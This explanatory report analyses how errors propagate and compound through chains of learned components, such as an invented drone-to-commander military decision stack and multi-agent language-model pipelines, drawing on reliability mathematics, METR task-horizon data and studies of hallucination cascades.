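# How errors compound when learned components feed a chain of decisions

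## What is a decision stack of learned components, and what counts as an error in it?

A decision stack is a chain of software components that turns raw data, such as camera images and radar returns, into findings, then into assessments, and finally into options for a person who must decide. Each step is a layer, and later layers use its output as evidence. Earlier layers, which engineers usually call "upstream", are closer to the raw data, and later, or "downstream", layers are closer to the decision.

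Armed forces already use systems of this kind. In October 2026 the US Marine Corps opened Maven, a battlefield management system that uses AI, to all its commands, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Automated cars are built similarly. In the typical architecture described in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), eight separate vision components feed modules for data fusion and mapping, which feed the modules that plan the car's path. Errors also occur in practice. In spring 2026 the US military began planning to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report, prepared with AI, about nuclear components aboard, according to Lillis and Cohen in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

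### Learned components and conventional software

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes programmed components, which people or code generators write in a programming language, from machine-learning components, which are trained models. In this report, "learned component" means a machine-learning component. Its behaviour comes from training on data, and it is wrong on some share of its inputs.

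For a programmed component, engineers can usually specify in advance what the output should be for every input, then check the code against that specification. Nobody can write such a specification for "recognise a pedestrian". As Salay and colleagues point out, people understand such categories partly through examples, and rules cover them only in part. An engineer can rule out some false detections by stating that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, but that does little to define a pedestrian. A set of training examples therefore takes the place of the specification. According to the National Academies, this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect an example for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms satisfy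 this assumption poorly.

Learned components make errors for several reasons. The signal may be ambiguous, as with a distant object in rain. The training data may have gaps, or a labeller may have put a box in the wrong place on an image. Training also tends to make a model more accurate on common cases and less accurate on rare ones. And a model may rely on an accidental pattern. The National Academies mention a model that was meant to tell bears from dogs and relied heavily on snow in the background.

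Developers can measure how often a component errs, but the result is a statistical estimate, and it holds only for inputs like those in the test. An invented example gives an idea of how far the rate can move. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of clear images and on 20% of foggy ones, and its developers test it on 10,000 images, 5% of them foggy. The expected error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

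With that many images the sampling uncertainty is small, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.2%. Now a unit takes the detector to a coast where half the images show fog:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

The model is the same as before. A larger test of the first kind would only have given a more precise estimate of a number that does not apply on the coast. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and it can arise in ordinary settings. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that learned from a university hospital's patients and was then used at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

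Salay and colleagues argue that learned components contain new kinds of faults but fail as most software does, by giving an incorrect output for some input. Much of the older engineering methods for handling failure therefore still apply, but the starting assumption changes. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating a trained model as an unreliable component that may err for unknown reasons at unknown times.

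### A stack with five layers

Little public information is available about military stacks. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design that runs from battlefield analysis to the choice of a plan, and note that published evaluations of complete systems remain limited. An invented stack is easier to reason about, so suppose a drone watches a road that a convoy will soon use, and five components connect its camera to the commander.

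| Layer | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector | Images from the drone | Boxes around possible vehicles, each with a score from 0 to 1 |
| 2. Tracker | Boxes and radar returns | Tracks: each object's position, speed and heading over time |
| 3. Classifier | Tracks, with the matching image cut-outs | A name for each object, such as "truck" |
| 4. Language model | Names, positions and other reports | A written assessment |
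| 5. Ranking model | The assessment and a list of the commander's own forces | Options for the commander, in order of preference |

All five layers have counterparts in real products or projects. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that combines satellite, radar and other feeds and uses vision models to detect and track objects. The paper adds that vendors advertise language models for drafting briefings, and that decision support systems can rank courses of action. It also warns that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny, so such descriptions don't establish how well the products work. The counterpart to the last layer is Thunderforge, a US defence project that, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), aims to use language models to draft operations plans and to test courses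 of action in automated wargames.

Developers could train one large network to go straight from the image to the option. Some have built cars this way, with a single model that turns camera data into steering commands. Salay and colleagues advised against it for safety work because an assessor can more easily understand a system made of distinct parts, and because retraining can arbitrarily change whatever internal structure a single network has. Separate layers let people inspect the system between components, but errors can also pass from one component to the next.

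### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a failure to report something that is there, and a false alarm is a report of something that isn't there. A component's miss rate is the share of real threats that it misses, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it reports as threats.

Misses and false alarms trade off against each other. The detector gives each candidate a score, and its operators choose a threshold above which a candidate counts as a detection. In 1,000 test scenes, 100 with a vehicle and 900 without, a threshold of 0.5 might produce 10 misses and 27 false alarms, a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might cut the misses to 4 but raise the false alarms to 90. The higher threshold produces fewer errors in total, 37 against 94, but a commander who expects rocket launchers along the road may well prefer the lower one because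 it misses fewer vehicles.

Later layers in a chain can examine a false alarm, and one of them may reject it, but a miss leaves them nothing to examine. If a vehicle gets no box, there is no track to name, and the briefing does not mention the vehicle.

The terms "miss" and "false alarm" apply more loosely higher in the stack. An assessment that leaves out a launcher listed in the data contains a miss, and one that mentions a launcher absent from the data contains a false alarm. Errors are harder to define for the ranking model, because there is usually no answer key for the best option, and two competent officers might order the same list differently.

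### Primary and propagated errors

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, distinguish primary errors from propagated errors. A layer makes a primary error when its input was sound, and a propagated error when an earlier layer gave it a wrong input. In their example from automated driving, the error is primary if the camera delivers a good image and the detector still overlooks a car. If heavy rain or fog spoils the image and the detector fails as a result, its error is propagated, and so is the next stage's error when it then places the car wrongly.

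An error changes form as it moves through the drone's stack. Suppose the drone passes over a pile of steel drainage pipes beside the road. The image is sharp and contains no vehicle, but the detector puts a box around the pipes, with a score of 0.62. At this stage the error is a box on an image, and a person looking at the image could see that it was wrong.

The tracker checks for a radar return at the same spot and finds one, since steel reflects radar. The return is accurate because something solid is there. The tracker joins it to the box and opens a track for a stationary vehicle, with coordinates. The classifier receives the track and the cut-out image. It was trained only on types of vehicle, so it has to output one, and the closest match for a row of long parallel tubes is a rocket launcher. The language model uses that name and those coordinates to write, "One rocket launcher is in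 position beside the northern road, within range of the bridge." The ranking model puts a strike on the launcher first, a detour for the convoy second and further observation third.

Suppose one component draws a bounding box in the wrong place. Later components turn the box into coordinates, then a label, then a statement about the enemy, and then a recommendation to fire. The commander reads the result as a sentence and a list.

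Only the detector made a primary error here. The language model's sentence matches the data it received, so a reviewer who compared the two would find no fault. An output can be judged against the layer's input or against the world. A propagated error can match the input and still be false about the world, even when the layer works exactly as its designers intended.

The classifier's error is a less clear case, but it counts as propagated under the definition because a correct label would have been available if the box had contained a real vehicle. One might still blame the designers for providing no label such as "not a vehicle". A practical test is to replace the wrong input with a right one and run the layer again. If the error disappears, it was propagated. If the language model had added that a crew was loading the launcher, with nothing in the data about a crew, it would have made a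 new primary error on top of the propagated one.

The two look alike in the records of a working system. Pan and colleagues stress that later errors aren't labelled with their origin, and that an earlier error raises the risk of a later one without guaranteeing it. The tracker might have dropped the box, for instance, if there had been no radar return from the roadside.

Military staffs knew the general problem long before there were trained models. Park and colleagues describe the standard staff procedure for analysing terrain and enemy before an operation. They observe that imprecise analysis makes predictions of the enemy's actions less accurate, and that plans built on those predictions may fail.

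### Series and parallel

Components are in series when the result depends on all of them. The five layers are in series. If one fails and no other makes up for it, the commander gets a wrong picture. Under simple assumptions, the chance that everything goes right is the product of the layers' separate chances of going right. Components are in parallel when one can cover for another. Pan and colleagues describe a driving system whose stages are in series, but whose first stage uses a camera and a laser scanner in parallel, so one can compensate when the other fails.

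How much a parallel component protects against errors depends on the rule that combines the answers. Suppose two sensors each miss 10% of vehicles and raise a false alarm in 3% of harmless scenes, and their errors are independent. If the system reports a vehicle whenever either sensor does, it misses only 1% of vehicles, but the false alarm rate rises to nearly 6%. If it reports a vehicle only when both agree, false alarms fall below 0.1%, but misses rise to 19%. For finding vehicles, the second rule puts the sensors in series, even though they would appear side by side in a diagram.

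The parallel component must also test for the same thing. In the case of the pipes, the radar could confirm that something solid stood by the road, but not that it was a vehicle. The tracker's rule treated confirmation of a solid object as confirmation of a vehicle.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability describes how often a component or system performs as specified. Safety concerns accidents and is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates the difference with an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner, less reliable walls can be safer if it has a valve that releases gas at a set pressure.

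*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) separates accuracy from safety by measuring them against different limits. For example, a car might stay in its lane by estimating its distance to the lane's edge. If the estimate is ten centimetres off while the car has half a metre to spare, the output is inaccurate but harmless. If the component overestimates the distance by more than the car has to spare, the steering can carry the car into the next lane. The same type of mistake by the same component can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on its size relative to the room available.

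An accurate output can be dangerous too. Smith and colleagues describe a lane-keeping component that correctly locates lane markings and measures the distance to them, but the markings are old ones that remain faintly visible after a road crew removed them. The drone's stack could fail in the same way if its designers gave no layer the task of establishing whose rocket launcher it had detected. Every layer might then be right about a real launcher that belongs to an ally.

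Component error rates still matter, but how low they must be depends on the rest of the system. The National Academies treat a component's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting more data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of handling the errors elsewhere in the design. A detector that draws one wrong box in fifty images may be good enough if the tracker discards nearly all the wrong boxes, but far too inaccurate if each one ends up as a sentence in a briefing.

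## How fast does reliability fall when every layer must be right?

Suppose each of the drone's five layers is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 scenes, the detector gets about 990 right. The tracker gets 99% of those right, which leaves about 980. After the classifier, the language model and the ranking model, about 951 scenes remain in which no layer has erred. The chance that all five layers are right is therefore 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, or 95.1%.

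For n layers with success rates r₁ to rₙ, the chance that all of them are right is

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Engineers call this product rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb and later on American missiles. His colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out the special case of n components with the same reliability r, where the system's reliability is R = rⁿ. Under this rule, a series system can be less reliable than its weakest component, contrary to the saying that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. For example, two components with reliabilities of 95% and 80% make a series system with a reliability of 76%.

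| Each layer is right | All 5 layers right | All 20 layers right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% |

Twenty separate models would be a lot, but an agent (a language model that works through a task by making a series of tool calls) easily takes twenty steps.

A designer usually has to work backwards from the overall reliability the commander needs, R, to the reliability each layer must have, r. If all n layers are equally reliable, r is the nth root of R. For 99% overall, each layer in a chain of five must be right about 99.8% of the time, which allows one error in about 500 cases. In a chain of twenty, each must be right about 99.95% of the time, which allows one error in about 2,000.

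When error rates are small, the total is close to their sum, so five layers that each err 1% of the time give a total error rate of about 5% (more precisely, 4.9%). The designer can therefore divide a permitted total of 1% unequally among the layers. If the language model can't get below 0.6%, the other four layers have about 0.4% left between them. If it can't get below 2%, the system will miss the target however much the other layers improve.

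### Accuracy alone and accuracy in the chain

People often object that the product rule assumes independent errors. Whether it does depends on which numbers go into it. Probability theory has an exact version, the chain rule, which holds for any events at all:

P(all right) = P(1 right) × P(2 right | 1 right) × P(3 right | 1 and 2 right) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". The count at the start of this section followed the chain rule because the tracker's 99% was a share of the 990 scenes the detector got right. The calculation assumes independence only when someone uses accuracies from separate tests of each component as the later factors.

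Multiplying stand-alone accuracies can underestimate or overestimate the accuracy of the whole stack. Suppose there are 1,000 scenes, 800 clear and 200 foggy. The detector is right on 99% of the clear scenes and 70% of the foggy ones, 932 in all. The classifier, tested alone with correct boxes, is right on 98% of the clear scenes and 60% of the foggy ones, 904 in all. Multiplying the two accuracies gives 84.3%. In the stack, though, the classifier gets correct boxes for relatively few foggy scenes, because the detector has already failed on many of them. If fog is the only link between their errors, both components are right on 776 clear scenes and 84 foggy ones, or 86.0% of the total, slightly more than the stand-alone accuracies predicted.

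Test results are too optimistic if the test inputs were cleaner than the real ones. Suppose developers test the classifier on boxes that people drew tightly around each vehicle, and it scores 95%. The detector's boxes include some road or cut off a bumper. These boxes still count as correct, but the classifier scores only 90% on them. If the detector is right 99% of the time, the two together are right about 89% of the time, rather than the 94% that the test results implied.

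We can put limits on the chance that all layers are right even if we don't know how their errors are linked, provided each layer's accuracy was measured on the kind of input it gets in service. The chance can't exceed the accuracy of the worst layer, and it can't fall below 100% minus the sum of the error rates. For five layers at 99%, it is therefore between 95% and 99%. It is 95% if no two layers ever fail on the same scene, and 99% if all five fail on exactly the same scenes.

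*Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a real design of this kind. A classifier flags vulnerable code, a second tool tries to repair it, and a classifier then checks the repairs. The paper assumes that the repair tool breaks nothing and that both classifiers have the same recall, the share of vulnerable samples that a classifier flags. The share of vulnerable code that the pipeline actually repairs is then the recall times the repair tool's fix rate.

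In an invented example, there are 100 vulnerable samples, the classifier's recall is 90% and the tool's fix rate is 80%. The classifier flags 90 samples and the tool repairs 72 of them. The last check overlooks about 2 of the 18 failed repairs, so about 74 of the 90 flagged samples pass, ignoring false alarms. An operator who looks only at the end of the pipeline sees a success rate of 82%, but the true rate is 72%, because the operator's figure counts the overlooked failures as successes and omits the 10 samples that the classifier never flagged.

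All of this concerns the chance that no layer errs. The final output can be right more often than that, because a later layer sometimes undoes an earlier error.

### Errors in measured quantities

"Right" and "wrong" suit a label better than they suit a position or a speed, which is always off by some amount. For measured quantities, engineers work with the variance, which is the average squared error if the errors have no consistent direction. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, gives the typical size of an error. If a result y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and their errors are independent, then

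σ_y² ≈ (∂y/∂x₁)² σ₁² + (∂y/∂x₂)² σ₂² + …

Each derivative is how much y changes when that input changes by one unit. This method is called first-order error propagation because it treats y as a straight-line function over the range of the errors. It adds variances, whereas the product rule multiplies probabilities.

Say the drone's tracker follows a truck along a straight road. It has two position fixes, x₁ and then x₂, ten seconds apart, each with a standard deviation of 5 metres. It estimates the speed as (x₂ − x₁)/10, which has a standard deviation of

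√(5² + 5²) / 10 = 0.71 metres per second.

To predict where the truck will be a minute after the second fix, the software adds 60 seconds of travel at that speed:

x₂ + 60 × (x₂ − x₁)/10 = 7x₂ − 6x₁.

The standard deviation of the prediction one minute ahead is 5 × √(7² + 6²), or 46 metres. Two minutes ahead it is 88 metres. Both fixes met the sensor's specification, and the arithmetic is correct. The error grew ninefold in a minute because prediction multiplies the error in speed by the time ahead. Errors that are only added together grow much more slowly. Four independent errors of 5 metres add up to 10 metres, because they partly cancel.

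An engineer who treated the errors in position and speed as independent would get 43 metres, which is wrong because x₂ enters both. The difference from the correct figure is small in this example, but the mistake is the same as in multiplying stand-alone accuracies.

We can convert the result back into a probability by setting a tolerance. If the next layer can work with a position within 50 metres of the truth, and the errors are normally distributed, the prediction is good enough about 72% of the time at one minute. At ten seconds, where the standard deviation is 11 metres, it is almost always good enough.

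The method needs a formula for y, and learned components seldom have a usable one. Mezzi and colleagues rejected the method for their pipeline for that reason and used coarser upper and lower bounds instead. A derivative also isn't much help for a classifier, because shifting a cut-out by a few pixels may leave the label unchanged or change it from "truck" to "launcher", with nothing in between.

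### The argument against long outputs

The best-known use of the product rule in AI is an argument that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made in talks from 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that models of this type could not be fixed without a major redesign.

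Papers on agents make the same calculation with steps instead of tokens, often under the name "compound error". In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 90.4% of the time over 10 steps and 36.6% over 100. They state that this assumes independent errors. They work for Lyzr and use the calculation to motivate their own remedy, a system in which several models vote on each step.

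The calculation also assumes that the task needs every step. An agent that opens the wrong file while exploring has made an error, but it may not affect the result. LeCun defines e to include only tokens that spoil the answer, whereas ordinary per-step accuracy falls with every error.

The assumption that errors are final is more doubtful, because a model can find and correct mistakes in what it has written. If an agent repaired nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate per step would drop from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 36.6% to 90.5%.

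Another assumption is that all steps are equally hard. This hardly matters for a single answer of known length, because the small error rates add up to the same total however unevenly they are spread, but it matters a great deal when extrapolating to longer answers. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer involve real decisions, each with a 0.5% chance of error, and the rest are safe. The answer is correct 90.5% of the time. Another 1,000 tokens would lower that to 81.8% if they contained 20 more decisions, but only to 89.6% if they contained two.

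Even where all the assumptions hold, the formula describes one model with a fixed e. A model with half that e can write about twice as much at the same reliability, so how far a chain can run is an empirical question.

### Success against task length

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve of success against length. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

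These horizons have grown fast. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. An agent that completed half of such tasks in, say, 2,000 steps each would have an effective error rate of about 0.035% per step. So even if reliability does decay exponentially, this has not prevented agents from completing long chains of steps.

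The individual figures are rough. Cotra's 12 hours had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time was steadier, changing by less than 10% in every variant.

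Real work may also be harder than the benchmark. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates from a different index, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but a gap that large is hard to explain as noise. An intelligence assessment is more like the messy work inside these companies than like the benchmark tasks.

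For a chain of decisions, the shape of the curve matters more than the horizon itself, because a commander needs far more than 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's first results roughly fitted the product rule in its simplest form. In Ord's model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies time until failure, calls this a constant hazard rate. Success then halves with every further stretch of length T, the agent's half-life:

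S(t) = 0.5^(t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time recovered poorly from their mistakes.

Some early results didn't fit a constant hazard. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, where a constant hazard predicts about three. People also did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

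Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the new evidence is an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks but shorter horizons at high reliability. If an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours, its 99% horizon is almost nine minutes with a constant hazard and about half a minute with k = 0.6. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long as the Weibull does. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR does not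 publish any, since measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The hazard may not actually fall within a task. Suppose agents have a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour of half of all tasks, and a constant 50% chance for the other half. Average success is 70% for one-hour tasks, 53% for two-hour tasks and 36% for four-hour tasks. A constant hazard starting from 70% would give 49% at two hours and 24% at four, so the combined curve looks as if agents became more reliable as they went along. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this ambiguity is general. The curves that people had taken as evidence of a falling hazard are equally compatible with one that stays constant or rises within every task.

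Tasks differ in this way. On those that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily.

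Zhao also ran a more direct test, using a chain of small sums in which each answer feeds the next and a program can check every step. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at both 24 and 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of the 800 short runs but only 573 of the 800 long ones. Most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Within the long runs, errors came faster in the second half, so the hazard rose rather than fell. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got its first 48 steps right less often when the task grew from 48 steps to 96, a drop of 31.5 percentage points.

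Both are small open models and the task is artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the systems that armed forces buy. But the result undermines the usual shortcut of measuring accuracy on a short task and raising it to the nth power, because lengthening the chain changed the accuracy of the steps already in it.

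## Do later layers pass errors on, worsen them or correct them?

Under the product rule, a scene is lost as soon as one layer errs. A model that allows for repairs needs two rates. Let p be the chance that a layer turns a right input into a wrong output, and let c be its correction rate, the share of wrong inputs that it puts right. If a share e of the inputs is wrong, the share of wrong outputs is

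p(1 − e) + (1 − c)e.

The term p(1 − e) is the rate of new errors, and (1 − c)e is the rate of old errors that remain. Suppose 1,000 scenes reach the drone's tracker, 100 of them with a wrong box, and the tracker has p = 2% and c = 50%. It spoils 18 of the 900 good scenes and repairs 50 of the 100 bad ones, so its output is wrong for 68 scenes, 18 with new errors and 50 with old ones.

If every layer has the same two rates, the share of wrong scenes moves towards the level at which new errors and repairs cancel:

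e* = p/(p + c).

The table starts from sound data and sets p at 2%.

| Correction rate | Wrong after 5 layers | Wrong after 20 layers | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Correction matters most in long chains. Over twenty layers, a correction rate of 10% cuts the error share by more than half, but over five layers it lowers the share by less than two percentage points. No correction rate brings the share much below 2%, because no later layer can correct the last layer's own errors.

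A designer can also use the balance level to judge whether one more layer would help. A reviewing layer with p = 2% and c = 50% lowers the error share if more than 3.8% of its inputs are wrong. If fewer are wrong, it adds more errors than it corrects.

The two-rate model assumes that p and c are the same at every layer, which is unlikely in the drone's stack. A layer can correct an error only if something in its input or training conflicts with the error. The tracker has the radar to check against, but the language model receives the words "rocket launcher" and a position, and unless another report contradicts them, it has nothing that points to drainage pipes. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes when one language-model agent hands an answer to another: the receiver can pass an error on, correct an error, or let a wrong answer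 override a right one. In the two-rate model, the third outcome counts towards p, along with ordinary slips.

### Errors that fade: automated driving

Pan and colleagues built their distinction between primary and propagated errors into a statistical model of when errors occur. A module has a constant error rate of its own. Each error in the stage before it raises that rate for a while, and the effect then fades, because a moving car keeps receiving new data that correct or override the old. In the version they used for their numerical example, the module's error rate at time t is

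λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβ exp(−β(t − tⱼ)).

The module's own error rate is λ₀, and the sum runs over the earlier stage's errors, at times tⱼ. β sets how fast the effect of each error fades. The strength, α, is the average number of extra errors that one earlier error causes in total.

In their example the module's own rate is 0.5 errors per unit of time. Two earlier modules each err at a rate of 0.2, with a strength of 0.3. The long-run rate is therefore

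0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

About a fifth of this, 0.12, is propagated. With β also at 0.3, the influence of an earlier error halves every 2.3 units of time.

Identifying which errors make up that fifth is much harder. Just after a single earlier error, the module's error rate is 0.59, of which 0.09 comes from the earlier error, so a new error at that moment still has an 85% chance of being primary. But the overall shares become clear over a long record. Pan and colleagues generated 100 artificial records from these settings, and their standard method recovered average values of 0.48 for the module's own rate and about 0.29 for the two strengths.

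The strength α plays nearly the same role as 1 − c in the two-rate model. In a long chain with one module per stage, the error rate settles at λ₀/(1 − α), or 1.43 times a module's own rate when α = 0.3. But one error can set off several later ones, so α can exceed 1, in which case errors multiply from stage to stage. The two-rate model can't represent this because it treats each output only as right or wrong.

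Pan and colleagues also used a driving simulator to plant errors in two object detectors, one for camera images and one for laser scans. They recorded the errors of the next module, which places objects on the road. The planted errors imitated weather such as snow, where the camera detector failed with a probability of 40% and the laser detector with 25%, and fog, where each failed with a probability of 60%. The researchers ran each of seven scenarios 30 times, for 200 seconds each time. They fitted their model and three standard reliability models that leave out error propagation to the first 180 seconds, then used each model to predict the number of errors in the last 20.

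In constant weather, all the models predicted about equally well. Errors propagated at a steady rate look like a higher error rate in the module itself, so a model loses little accuracy by ignoring their origin. When the bad weather came in two bursts of 50 seconds, the propagation model was clearly more accurate, though it had the advantage of using the detectors' error records, which the others did not use. The study supports the claim that earlier errors help to predict later ones. It gives little evidence of how large the propagated share is in real cars, because the researchers chose the detectors' error rates from published tests.

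The assumption that errors fade suits the lower layers of the drone's stack, where a new image soon replaces the last one. It suits the upper layers less well, because once the language model has sent its assessment, a better image won't change the text unless someone runs the stack again.

### Two language-model chains with opposite results

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 chains in which two or three language models in turn answered a question on a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Software split each answer into single claims and compared them with a set of reference facts, giving a "hallucination score" from 0 to 1, where higher meant a worse match. In the three-model chains, the score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third, so later models seemed to correct earlier ones.

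Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, found nearly the reverse in a chain that writes financial reports. One agent extracts figures from company filings, a second computes changes and ratios, a third turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. After the extraction step, they replaced 346 figures across 140 questions with false ones, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. They asked GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, to flag suspicious claims at each step.

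| Output of | Flagged by GPT-4o | Found by matching against true figures | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both methods missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final reports. In the paper's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst reports an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes it to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the analysis.

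The most likely reason for the opposite results is that the agents had different information to check answers against. In the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues, each agent saw the original question and every earlier answer, and a large language model's training data also covers photosynthesis extensively. In the financial chain, each agent saw only the previous agent's text. Few models could recall the true figure from training, and a figure 15% too high looks plausible. Singh and Pawar's data support this explanation. When four models inspected the raw figures at the first step, they caught 71% to 98% of the false percentages, which were often absurd, but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts.

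The tasks also differed, as one chain kept rewriting the same answer while the other turned figures into ratios and then ratios into prose. Both main results depend on how the researchers measured errors.

### What a falling score can hide

The hallucination score is an average over claims, so an agent can lower it by deleting unsupported claims without correcting any. If four of an answer's ten claims are unsupported, the unsupported share is 40%. Deleting two of those four lowers the share to 25%.

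Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that agents corrected 35.2% of them and brought 19.4% closer to the facts. Agents left 21.3% unchanged, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In another 3.8%, they distorted or removed a claim that had been sound. Factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Accuracy differs from the hallucination score, which counts any claim without a close match among the reference facts as unsupported, even if it is true.

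The order of the models explains part of the improvement. In the main experiment GPT-5.3 always came first and LLaMA-3-70B always came third, since the averages for those models and positions are identical. LLaMA might have scored better in any position. A smaller experiment with all six orders helps separate the two effects. Chains that ended in GPT-5.3 finished with hallucination scores of 0.326 and 0.338, whereas GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 in first position. Its score was therefore about 0.09 lower at the end of a chain than at the start, compared with the headline fall of 0.15. This suggests that a little over half of the fall came from working on earlier answers, and the rest from the choice of the last model. The chains that ended in GPT-5.3 also had the highest factual accuracy of the six, despite their worse hallucination scores.

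A language model assigned part of the score, which adds some uncertainty. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automatic judge that marked agents down for reporting a teammate's mistake. In a chain, a judge like this would penalise later layers for reporting earlier errors, which is the behaviour one hopes to find.

The fall in detection in the financial chain is also ambiguous, because a false figure can escape detection when later agents bury it in prose or when they leave it out. In a second version of the chain, which used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, 39% of the false figures were gone by the end. Some of the 23.7% that "went unnoticed" may therefore have been absent. But leaving out a false figure doesn't always remove the error. If the writer drops the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% rise that follows from it,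 the report is still wrong, even though a program that searches for the false figure finds nothing.

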